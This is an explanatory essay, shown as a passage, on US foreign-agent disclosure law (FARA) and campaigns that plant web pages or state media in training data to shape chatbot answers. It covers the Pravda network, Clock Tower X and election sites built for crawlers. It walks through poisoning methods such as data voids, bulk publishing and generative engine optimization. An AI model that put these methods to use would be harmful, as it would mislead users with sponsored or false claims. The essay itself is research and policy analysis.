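# Foreign influence disclosure law and attempts to shape AI models

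## How foreign influence disclosure works, and how outsiders can shape a chatbot's answers

Foreign influence disclosure laws require people who do persuasion work for a foreign government to say publicly whom they work for. The best known is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA. Under FARA, a foreign government can hire an American publicity firm to make its case, but the firm has to register with the Department of Justice as that government's agent, file its contract, report the money and label what it distributes. Anyone can read the filings online.

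Some governments now try to influence AI chatbots as well as people. They pay for web pages that ChatGPT or Claude may pick up and repeat, and they could also approach the companies that build those systems directly. Whether the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers any of these efforts depends on what Congress wanted to expose and on how outside material gets into a chatbot's answers.

### A law about who is paying

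FARA grew out of concern about Nazi propaganda. In March 1934 the House of Representatives set up a special committee under John McCormack to investigate it. The committee's mandate, which opens the U.S. House of Representatives' *Investigation of Nazi and Other Propaganda* (1935), also covered other "subversive propaganda" directed from abroad. McCormack later gave his colleagues the example of Ivy Lee, who ran one of the country's most powerful public relations firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026), Lee's firm worked for a Swiss company that the German dye industry controlled. Lee admitted knowing that his reports went on to members of the German government, including advice on what speeches they should make for American audiences.

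Congress responded to foreign propaganda by requiring disclosure. "Such propaganda is not prohibited under the proposed bill," the House Judiciary Committee wrote in 1937, as quoted in Barry's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). The bill would tell Americans who promoted the propaganda and who paid for it, and the committee hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter some propagandists. The Justice Department still describes the law this way. In its public brochure, which Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) reproduces in part, the department says that foreign governments routinely try to influence American policy and public opinion, sometimes by hiring lobbyists, publicists or former officials, and that such efforts "are legal—if they are transparent."

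Disclosure law relies on readers to judge a message for themselves once they know who paid for it. Someone who knows that a ministry paid for a pamphlet can decide whether to discount it, and no official has to rule on whether it is true. This works only if the reader gets the payer's name along with the message.

Over the next six decades the law's focus shifted from propaganda toward lobbying. Amendments in 1942 moved its administration from the State Department to the Justice Department and required agents to label their "political propaganda" and file copies. After the war prosecutors rarely used it. Interest revived in 1962, when foreign governments lobbied Congress intensely over sugar import quotas and the Senate ordered an investigation. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, said on the floor that "the trench coat has been replaced by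 the gray flannel suit." The committee's resulting report, *Foreign Agents Registration Act Amendments* (1965), concluded that lawyer-lobbyists and public relations counsel had taken the place of the old subversive agent.

The 1966 amendments followed that diagnosis. They tied registration more closely to what an agent does for a foreign principal (the government, party, company or person the agent works for) and added the term "political activities" for attempts to influence policy. In 1995 Congress let many lobbyists for foreign companies follow a lighter set of rules instead of FARA, and it replaced the phrase "political propaganda" with the more neutral "informational materials". The older purpose survived these changes, since political activities still include attempts to sway any section of the American public. Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2018), a law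 firm's guide last updated in March 2026, counts only about 550 current registrants.

By 1965, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had found numerous cases in which material from foreign agents reached the public through the mass media with no indication of its source. The committee thought effective legislation against this was impossible and left the policing to media executives. A chatbot that answers from planted pages raises the same problem, with the chatbot as the intermediary instead of the media.

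Two related laws come up repeatedly alongside FARA. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires disclosure of paid lobbying of federal officials, whether the client is American or foreign. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the Attorney General.

### Training data and retrieval

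Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). A developer trains a model by having it predict each next word in an enormous body of text, called the training data. After each round of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. The finished model does not store the text itself, but its weights retain traces of it, ranging from a general slant on a subject to, occasionally, a passage the model can reproduce word for word.

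Much of that text comes from the open web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes how Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in roughly two billion pieces of content with each monthly release, feeds many of the world's largest training pipelines. Developers then filter what they take from it and remove duplicates.

Retrieval happens later, when a person asks a question. The chatbot searches the web and adds the text of some of the pages it finds to the question. The model then writes its answer from this combined text, usually with links. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and a search for the same question may return different pages the next day.

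Someone who plants a page can get it into a chatbot's answers through retrieval or through training data. Retrieval is much faster, because a new page can work as soon as the search tool behind the chatbot lists it and ranks it high enough. A page aimed at training data can work only after a crawler archives it, a developer selects it, and that developer trains and releases a model. This delay limited DFRLab's study of the Pravda network, a large collection of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. It could not test whether a model had memorized them, because the training data for the most suitable open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

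A chatbot's operator can stop retrieving from a bad domain by adding it to a blocklist, but material already in the model's weights is slower and harder to remove. Developers can train a finished model to answer a particular question differently, so DFRLab somewhat overstates the problem when it writes that the only fix is a full and very expensive retrain. But developers can only correct the answers they know about. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to research suggesting that a developer cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model. Filtering the data before training is cheaper. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one developer that screened its Russian-language data by topic because of Russian state propaganda.

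For disclosure, the most important difference between retrieval and training is that retrieval leaves links, which researchers can trace and count. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that prompts in Russian drew about five times as many citations of Russian state media as prompts in English did. Training leaves no links, so the best an outsider can do is give a model the opening of a known article and see whether it supplies the rest. When DFRLab tried this, Llama continued almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The web archive Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

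A failed test of this sort proves little, since a model can pick up a slant from text it cannot recite. A list of suspect domains is also of limited use. Waight and colleagues matched over 3.1 million documents in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset, to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites first. They observe that this kind of influence "severs information and opinion from their source", a link that FARA exists to preserve.

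Planting text can also fail for simple technical reasons. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media under other names, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, and the archived pages that DFRLab spot-checked were missing the text.

### Data voids, LLM grooming and generative engine optimization

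A planted page does best where it has little competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when relevant pages are few, absent or deeply problematic. Their example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Almost nobody searches for it or writes about it, so one person with a new website and a little search optimization could get onto the first page of results. Voids can also open suddenly. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people rushed to search for the town, but there was very little about it on the web. Manipulators tied its name to the left-wing label "Antifa" within hours, and a Newsweek headline repeated the association.

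For a chatbot, a void is a question that so few reliable pages address that a few planted ones can dominate the answer. An entire language can be a void. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of a widely used set of web training data comes from state media, a category in which they include independent public broadcasters. In 2025 the share was 0.19% in English and 17.8% in Uyghur. They also found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the late jump came from independent outlets blocking the crawlers, which means that reliable publishers can create a void by withholding their pages.

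"LLM grooming" is a newer term for publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The evidence was partly that the Pravda network's sites served human readers badly. They had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, yet they published articles at an extraordinary rate. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the most likely audience was automated, but acknowledged that the operators might also just want to saturate the web or make people believe claims by repeating them. Some writers reserve the term for attempts to influence training data. An article abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council distinguishes this narrow sense from a broader one that includes retrieval. The broader sense is more useful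 here because someone publishing pages doesn't have to choose between targeting training data and targeting retrieval.

Grooming and data voids can both help explain why a chatbot cites a Pravda site, although they are sometimes presented as rival explanations. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited four chatbots and found few citations of Pravda sites, almost all in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They interpret this as a sign of scarce information rather than manipulation. The finding about where the citations occur is useful, but it is less convincing as evidence against manipulation. A void explains why a chatbot cites a poor source, but somebody still had to publish that source. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose, and anyone planting pages would benefit from targeting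 questions nobody else has answered.

Businesses can also shape chatbots' answers for commercial purposes. *GEO* (2023) introduced "generative engine optimization", which means writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots are more likely to cite them. It reported that its methods could raise a page's visibility in answers by up to 40%, and a website owner can apply them without access to the chatbot's inner workings. It is harder to predict what people will ask. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that content creators rarely know the full range of questions about their topic, and tries to write for questions they have not seen.

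The American Sunlight Project distinguishes grooming from optimization by its malign intent, which is hard to establish from outside and depends on who is judging. Technique is a better way to tell them apart, since grooming relies on volume and optimization relies on how each page is built, though a single campaign can use both.

### Three test cases

Case A is Clock Tower X, a US firm that Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pays to publish web pages aimed at chatbots. Its head, Brad Parscale, managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for a time. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports from federal filings that the ministry hired the firm in August 2025 through Havas Media, a French public relations company, for $6 million, and that a December update raised the sum to $9 million. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in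 attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the contract calls for websites and content to deliver "framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the paper that ChatGPT and Claude were among the targets.

Like Ivy Lee's arrangement, this one links an American firm to a government through a foreign company. The paperwork is inconsistent about that chain. An exhibit that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June names HAVAS Media Network as the foreign principal, while the U.S. Department of Justice's list of the firm's filings has "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

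Case B, modeled on the Pravda network, is a network of sites run from abroad with no US agent. VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign information operations, exposed the wider operation in February 2024, and a year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 distinct sites. The sites aggregate content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce none of their own, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

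The network is often said to publish 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project extrapolated that figure from ten sites, each sampled for 48 hours in early 2025. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The group thought its estimate was too low because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. *TildeOpen LLM* later presents the estimate as a count of what the network published "in 2024 alone". The scale is enormous either way. The important fact for the test case is that nobody inside the United States works on the sites, although Americans, American crawlers and American chatbots can all read them.

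In case C, a foreign government, or someone acting for it, asks an AI developer to change how its model answers or supplies the developer with data, rather than planting a page. Developers can change their models' answers. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it toward a particular political topic, and that Google suspended its Gemini model's images of people after complaints.

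The details of case C are hypothetical and can vary. An embassy might write to a developer's policy staff about the name the model uses for a disputed territory. A consultant might raise the same point over lunch without mentioning a client. A ministry might offer a clean, well-edited archive in a language for which the developer is short of text. The archive would help speakers of that language, but it would also put the ministry's account of events into the training data. If the developer agrees to any of these, researchers will find no planted page on the web, and users will see only the new answer.

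## Evidence that planted web pages change what chatbots say

To show that a planted page changes a chatbot's answer, a researcher would ideally ask the same question with and without the page on the web and compare the replies. Outsiders can rarely do this because they control neither the search tool nor the training data, and the page is usually up before they hear of it. Most studies instead take a claim that propaganda sites have already published, ask chatbots about it and count the answers that repeat it. Results range from 5% to 71% across studies, and much of that variation comes from the choice of questions.

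### Questions that only propaganda sites answer

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that monitors online disinformation, reported the highest rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5, from the US company Anthropic, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, both of which can search the web. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

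The questions came from known data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled. This suited GDI's aim of testing an automated way to probe for state narratives where it already knew a void existed. The 70% figure is therefore closer to a worst case, the rate when somebody asks exactly the question that only Russian sites have answered. It isn't an estimate of how often Claude repeats Russian claims in general.

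One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says this never happened, which is why no mainstream outlet covered it. Mistral replied that Russia had taken the village as of August 2026, and cited Russia's Ministry of Defense with no caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and Russian state media, and added that it had found no independent confirmation from Ukrainian officials or the groups that track the front line.

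Both replies count as repeating the claim, but Claude's is arguably a good answer to that question. GDI itself writes that citing a state-aligned site is fine if the answer names the source and supplies the context. How often a model presented a claim as true is a more useful measure. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim, and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

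Even these figures are less reliable than they look. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got eight different answers, ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence for the claim. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers come from only 16 questions, and a different 16 might have given quite different rates.

Claude also searched the web in two ways during the test, and only one of them produced citations. GDI therefore had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources Claude had used, even though retrieval is supposed to make the sources of a chatbot's answers traceable.

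GDI did run something close to the experiment with and without the pages. It compared 34 matched answers from Claude, with and without a list of 191 sites for its search to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of the answers without the list, but behind only one with it. The answers themselves changed little, with 10 of the 34 agreeing with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample is too small to show whether excluding the sites made a difference.

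This weakens the case that the listed pages caused the chatbots' answers. The claims may already have spread to sites that weren't on the list, or the wording of the question may have been enough to prompt a yes. GDI calls exclusion lists a partial solution, but on this evidence even that overstates how well they work.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

Much of the argument over planted pages concerns the Pravda network, on which case B is based. NewsGuard put the network at about 150 sites, and according to an article in Lawfare, they publish tens of thousands of articles a week.

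In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Some cited Pravda articles directly. Mistral's chatbot, for example, used one as its source for the false story that a Ukrainian interpreter had fled to Bulgaria. Another false story involved an invented Danish F-16 pilot, a data void because news organizations had no reason to write about him.

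Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for scoring the answers. They also write that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the *Lawfare* article describes the 33% as claims repeated "as fact". Nobody outside NewsGuard can check which account is right without the scoring rules.

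Their own audit is much easier to check. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and from Bern. They ran each chatbot four separate times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five matched narrow claims in Pravda stories, with names and places too obscure for anyone to have debunked the claims.

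Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Just four of those 34 used the link to support a claim. Many of the others included a warning, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which lends credibility to a site that republishes Russian state media.

All 34 links to Pravda sites came in reply to NewsGuard's prompts or the narrow ones, and none came in reply to prompts about widely debunked claims. Almost all came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot gave 104 of the 416 answers, so it must have linked to Pravda sites in about three out of ten of its answers. A Copilot user who asked about an obscure claim in April 2025 was therefore more likely to get a Pravda link than the 8% average suggests.

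This pattern is evidence against one version of the grooming theory, in which the network's content has spread throughout the training data and tilts answers on every subject. It is little evidence either way about retrieval, because planted pages would surface mainly in data voids.

Later studies suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in the first audits. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which tested how chatbots use Russian state media. Across 300 queries in five languages, 18% of the responses contained material that ISD attributed to the Russian state, including material from sites with ties to Russian intelligence agencies. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources. In July 2026 Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews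 that researchers had again found mainstream models, including Google's Gemini, citing pro-Russian propaganda from an outlet under European Union sanctions.

### Why the rates differ

The main audits asked different things and counted different things:

| Study | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, ten chatbots | Answer repeats the claim | 33% |
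| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 English prompts, broad and narrow, four chatbots | Answer supports the claim | 5% |
| | | Answer links to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 queries in five languages | Answer contains Russian state-attributed material | 18% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids, two models | Answer repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
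| | | Answer presents the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |

The range narrows considerably when only answers that endorse a false claim are counted. GDI's rates fall to 20% and 34%, and Alyukov and colleagues' rate stays at 5%. Part of the remaining gap comes from topics, because three of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 prompts concerned claims that were easy to find debunked. Timing may also matter, because their audit came weeks after NewsGuard's report and reused five of its prompts, so developers had a chance to react.

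The wording of a question also affects the result. ISD phrased some queries neutrally and wrote others to draw out pro-Russian answers. Kremlin-attributed sources appeared in almost a quarter of replies to the malicious queries and just over a tenth of replies to the neutral ones. Leading questions are worth testing because people who half believe a rumor ask them. A fair audit would report the two kinds separately, as ISD did.

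Language matters at least as much. Alyukov and colleagues tested only in English, where reliable sources are most plentiful. Prompts in Russian draw far more citations of Russian state media, so an English-only audit will tend to understate how often Russian speakers see them.

A benchmark linked to Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks Russian propaganda, measured how well models pushed back on propaganda narratives with web search switched off. The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, and a separate AI model, calibrated against Propastop's experts, graded the answers. Claude models took six of the top ten places, with Claude Opus 4.7 first, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

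One family of models tops that benchmark and also repeats 70% of the claims in GDI's test. The specific models and scoring rules differ, but retrieval probably explains much of the contrast. Training can prepare a model to rebut a narrative that has circulated for years, but it can't supply recent facts, such as whether a particular village changed hands last month. The chatbot has to search for those, and if it finds only Russian pages, it must either answer from them or report that it found nothing better.

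### State media in training data

The evidence on training data is stronger than the evidence on retrieval in one respect, because it includes controls. It also concerns different material, since the six linked studies by Waight and colleagues examine ordinary state propaganda written for human readers. That propaganda ended up in training data because it was free, abundant and easy to crawl.

The study began with two collections of Chinese text: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. Documents that matched either collection made up 1.64% of the Chinese portion of the CulturaX dataset and outnumbered documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24%,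 depending on the keyword. For documents about soccer or the weather, it stayed near the overall rate.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues ran the same kind of completion test as DFRLab, using 20-word phrases distinctive of the state material. The OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as high as the rate for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general, so these models were very probably trained on the state material.

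Waight and colleagues trained a small open model further on the scripted articles, and its answers became more favorable to China's government. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model called it an autocratic country before the extra training and a democratic one afterwards. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese. Other research suggests that deliberately planted training text can alter a model's behavior. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely such experiments resemble the training of a commercial model.

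To test commercial models, the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language and unlabeled, and picked the one more favorable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time for questions unrelated to China, as chance would predict. When an AI model judged the answers, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt more often for larger models, with rates of 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

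Two findings suggest that chatbots' favorable answers about China don't come only from Chinese speakers writing more kindly about the country. In the training experiment, scripted and unscripted news had different effects. Researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favorable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English, and this pattern weakened or reversed where the press was freer. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-country pattern is only a correlation, and that no one has a model trained in a world without state media for comparison. Their argument relies on all six studies supporting the same conclusion. They repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication and got the same results, so the finding doesn't depend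 on the much older GPT-3.5.

Waight and colleagues judge the influence so far to be "indirect and unintentional", which limits what their study can show about case B. The study establishes that large amounts of government text can bias a model, but the Chinese state had decades of coordinated output in a language used mostly in its own country. The researchers expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a critical mass of text, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. The Pravda network meets the first two conditions. Its English output doesn't meet the third because it competes with far too much other text, but its large output in Serbian faces less competition.

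The topics a government chooses to cover in its state media may matter as much as how much it publishes. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state outlets in a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries. Russia's English-language outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine. A model's training data is therefore more likely to include the Russian account of a dispute in a third country than the Ukrainian one.

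### Two cases from the 2026 midterms

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota during the 2024 campaign.

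By the next morning, chatbots were repeating the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports NewsGuard's finding that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

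No developer trains and releases a model overnight, so the chatbots must have picked up the claim through retrieval. For some hours the accusation was online without a rebuttal, the same kind of void that breaking news created after the Sutherland Springs shooting in 2017. It's unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. It posted a video for people to watch, and the chatbots may have repeated the story as a side effect. A disclosure rule limited to material written for machines would not cover a video made for people.

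In the other case, the pages show the clearest signs of having been written for machines, and their author is unknown. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes research by VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, on a network of sites with names like "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". VisionHeight first reported 37 sites in six states. It later told Johnson that the operation covered at least 14 states and 460 pages. Each state had five or six sites, which cited one another. Some posed as news outlets and others as opinion pages.

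These pages repeat hundreds of times, with small changes of wording, that a given candidate "is the stronger choice" for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue. Many news publishers block AI crawlers, but whoever built these sites set them to allow crawlers from the major US AI companies. This worked at least once. VisionHeight confirmed that the AI search service Perplexity cited one of the pages, on a site called Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer.

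Two weeks later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that fit the same description and targeted key House races. ChatGPT drew on them in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A company can apparently keep such pages out of its answers, at least once it is looking for them.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users will seldom run into planted material, because they would have to ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic. That is reassuring about biological laboratories in Armenia, one of the subjects in their narrow prompts, but much less so about local elections. It is normal for a voter to ask a question of this kind, such as which candidate for a state judgeship would be better on some local issue.

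VisionHeight doesn't attribute the sites to anyone, and nobody has come forward as their funder, whereas Clock Tower X has to name its payer in public filings. Americans have run similar sites before. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 sites with local-sounding names that mixed community news with items slanted in favor of Democrats. Nine of the ten states on its list are also among VisionHeight's 14, though any operator interested in close elections would pick much the same states. The Columbia Journalism Review traced at least $1.6 million from three political action committees to a network of local-looking sites that boosted conservative candidates. No one can tell from the pages alone whether the 2026 sponsor is American or has a foreign client. If the sponsor is American and has no foreign client, foreign influence law does not apply, however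 deceptive the pages are.

### From a changed answer to a changed mind

All of these studies measure chatbots' answers, and none of the audits measured any of the steps by which a planted page could change someone's opinion. For that to happen, a real person has to ask the right question, read the part of the answer that came from the page, believe it and keep believing it.

The closest evidence comes from Waight and colleagues' tests with real questions. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, along with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same difference in slant between Chinese and English as before. So people do ask the kind of question that produces the slant, but no one knows what they made of the answers.

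A growing number of experiments show that chatbots can persuade people, and Waight and colleagues cite them as a reason for concern. But those experiments mostly test a model that argues for a position. One sentence from a planted page, included in an answer with several other sources and perhaps a caveat, is much less persuasive. It may still persuade more than a social media post, because it answers a question the reader asked. The Council on Foreign Relations raises this concern, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it on planted material.

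The record of older influence campaigns is a reason for caution. Johnson notes that social media operations mostly get little or no traction with Americans. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a commercial contractor seeking renewal has the same incentive.

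AI companies could answer part of this because they hold the logs of what people ask and which sources the answers draw on. Alyukov and colleagues want them to release such data in aggregate. X's view counter shows how many people viewed the Talarico video, but nobody has published a count of how many got the false accusation from Gemini, AI Overview or Copilot. Google and Microsoft did not respond when NewsGuard asked for comment.

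## When FARA requires registration for web pages aimed at chatbots

FARA can apply to a planted page whether or not the page changes anyone's mind. The statute, reprinted in full in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, requires people to register if they act as the agent of a foreign principal and carry out one of several listed activities within the United States, unless an exemption applies.

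Courts have interpreted few of these terms, so most of the guidance comes from advisory opinions. Anyone unsure about a planned activity can describe it to the FARA Unit, the Justice Department office that administers the law. The unit replies with an opinion stating the department's "present enforcement intention" and publishes a redacted version. The law firm Covington says these opinions are sometimes light on legal analysis and difficult to apply to other facts.

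In October 2025 the department put 17 new opinions, including some of the most relevant ones, on its website without an announcement, then took them down within a week. Kelner, a lawyer at Covington, reported that readers could find them only through keyword searches, and thought it unclear how far anyone could rely on them. That doubt has since eased. According to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, the department officially posted 28 opinions in the autumn of 2026, including 16 that it had earlier released by mistake.

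### Foreign principals and their agents

Foreign principals include foreign governments and political parties, companies organized or based abroad, and almost any individual outside the United States. It is hard to find out whether an anonymous website has such a principal. The statute makes this a little easier by not requiring the government to prove the exact identity of a principal outside the United States. For the election sites that VisionHeight found, prosecutors would need to show that somebody abroad was behind them, but not which ministry or company.

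Under FARA, a person can become a foreign principal's agent by following its orders, by working under its direction or control, or simply by doing what it requests. Ordinary agency law is narrower because it requires the principal to have control over the agent. In a 1982 case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a federal appeals court held that FARA's test has a different purpose, which is to decide whether the relationship "warrants registration" so that the public is informed. The Justice Department relied on that case when it proposed new FARA regulations in the Federal Register (2025). Several commenters had asked the department to adopt the ordinary definition, but it refused because acting at a foreign principal's request can be enough under FARA.

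It is unclear how little a foreign principal's request can involve and still make someone an agent, and Covington says the one court decision that touches on the point offers little practical help. An agent needs neither a written contract nor a fee. The Justice Department has said it looks for evidence of "tasking", meaning that the principal gave the agent a job to do. FARA.us' *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* says this evidence is usually contract language, payments, reporting lines and emails. The guide also cites a court ruling that shared staff and offices and similar opinions did not make one organization the agent of another.

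A blogger who admires a foreign government and writes pages for chatbots on his own initiative is not its agent. If an embassy official emails him to ask for ten pages on a border dispute and he writes them, he may well be its agent, even if he is not paid.

Using a middleman does not exempt a publisher from FARA. The law also covers people who act at the request of someone "any of whose activities" a foreign principal finances or directs, wholly or in major part. If a ministry pays an advertising agency, which then hires an American web publisher, the publisher is still linked to the ministry under FARA. One commenter wanted the department to consider only the foreign principal's role in the particular work at issue, not its role in the middleman's other business. The department chose not to define agency in its proposed regulations.

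### Activities that count

The broadest of the listed activities is "political activities". The term covers anything a person does with the intent or belief that it will "in any way influence" a federal official or "any section of the public within the United States". The influence must concern American domestic or foreign policy, or the political interests, policies or relations of a foreign government or party.

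A page defending a foreign government's conduct in a war plainly fits the definition of political activity. A page recommending a candidate for a state judgeship is harder to classify. The Justice Department concluded in a February 2024 opinion, described in FARA.us' *DOJ’s FARA Unit Releases 15 New Advisory Opinions*, that "Government of the United States" means the federal government, not the states. If "policies of the United States" has the same limit, a foreign-funded campaign about purely state matters might not be a political activity. A campaign about a House race would fit the definition much more easily.

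FARA separately lists several kinds of publicity and advisory work:

- A public-relations counsel informs, advises or represents a principal in a public relations matter involving its political or public interests.
- A publicity agent publishes or disseminates information "of any kind".
- An information-service employee supplies or publishes information or data about a foreign country, government, party or company.
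- A political consultant informs or advises someone about American policy or a foreign country's political interests.

A specialist in generative engine optimization could fall into one of these categories without publishing anything. Suppose a foreign ministry writes its own pages about a territorial dispute and hires an American to advise on headings and phrasing that chatbots tend to pick up. He is a public-relations counsel because he advises the ministry on public relations about its political interests. He may also be a political consultant, although the department has traditionally read that term narrowly. Covington cites a 1989 letter to Congress in which the department said that Henry Kissinger did not have to register for merely advising foreign clients. After the department invited suggestions for new regulations in December 2021, commenters asked it to make the narrow reading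 official. It declined in the January 2025 proposal because under that reading "political consultant" would add nothing to "political activities".

FARA also covers handling money within the United States for a foreign principal, a provision the Justice Department rarely used until recently. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes an October 2024 opinion about a US nonprofit that had agreed with a foreign research institute to host a conference abroad and pay some of the costs, including travel for American policymakers and journalists. The department told the nonprofit to register solely because of those payments, even though the nonprofit was spending its own money. By that reasoning, an American whose only role is paying freelance writers to produce a foreign government's web pages would probably have to register too.

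### When the first reader is a crawler

A crawler is neither a federal official nor a section of the public, so a publisher whose pages attract almost no human visitors could argue that its work influences only software and falls outside "political activities".

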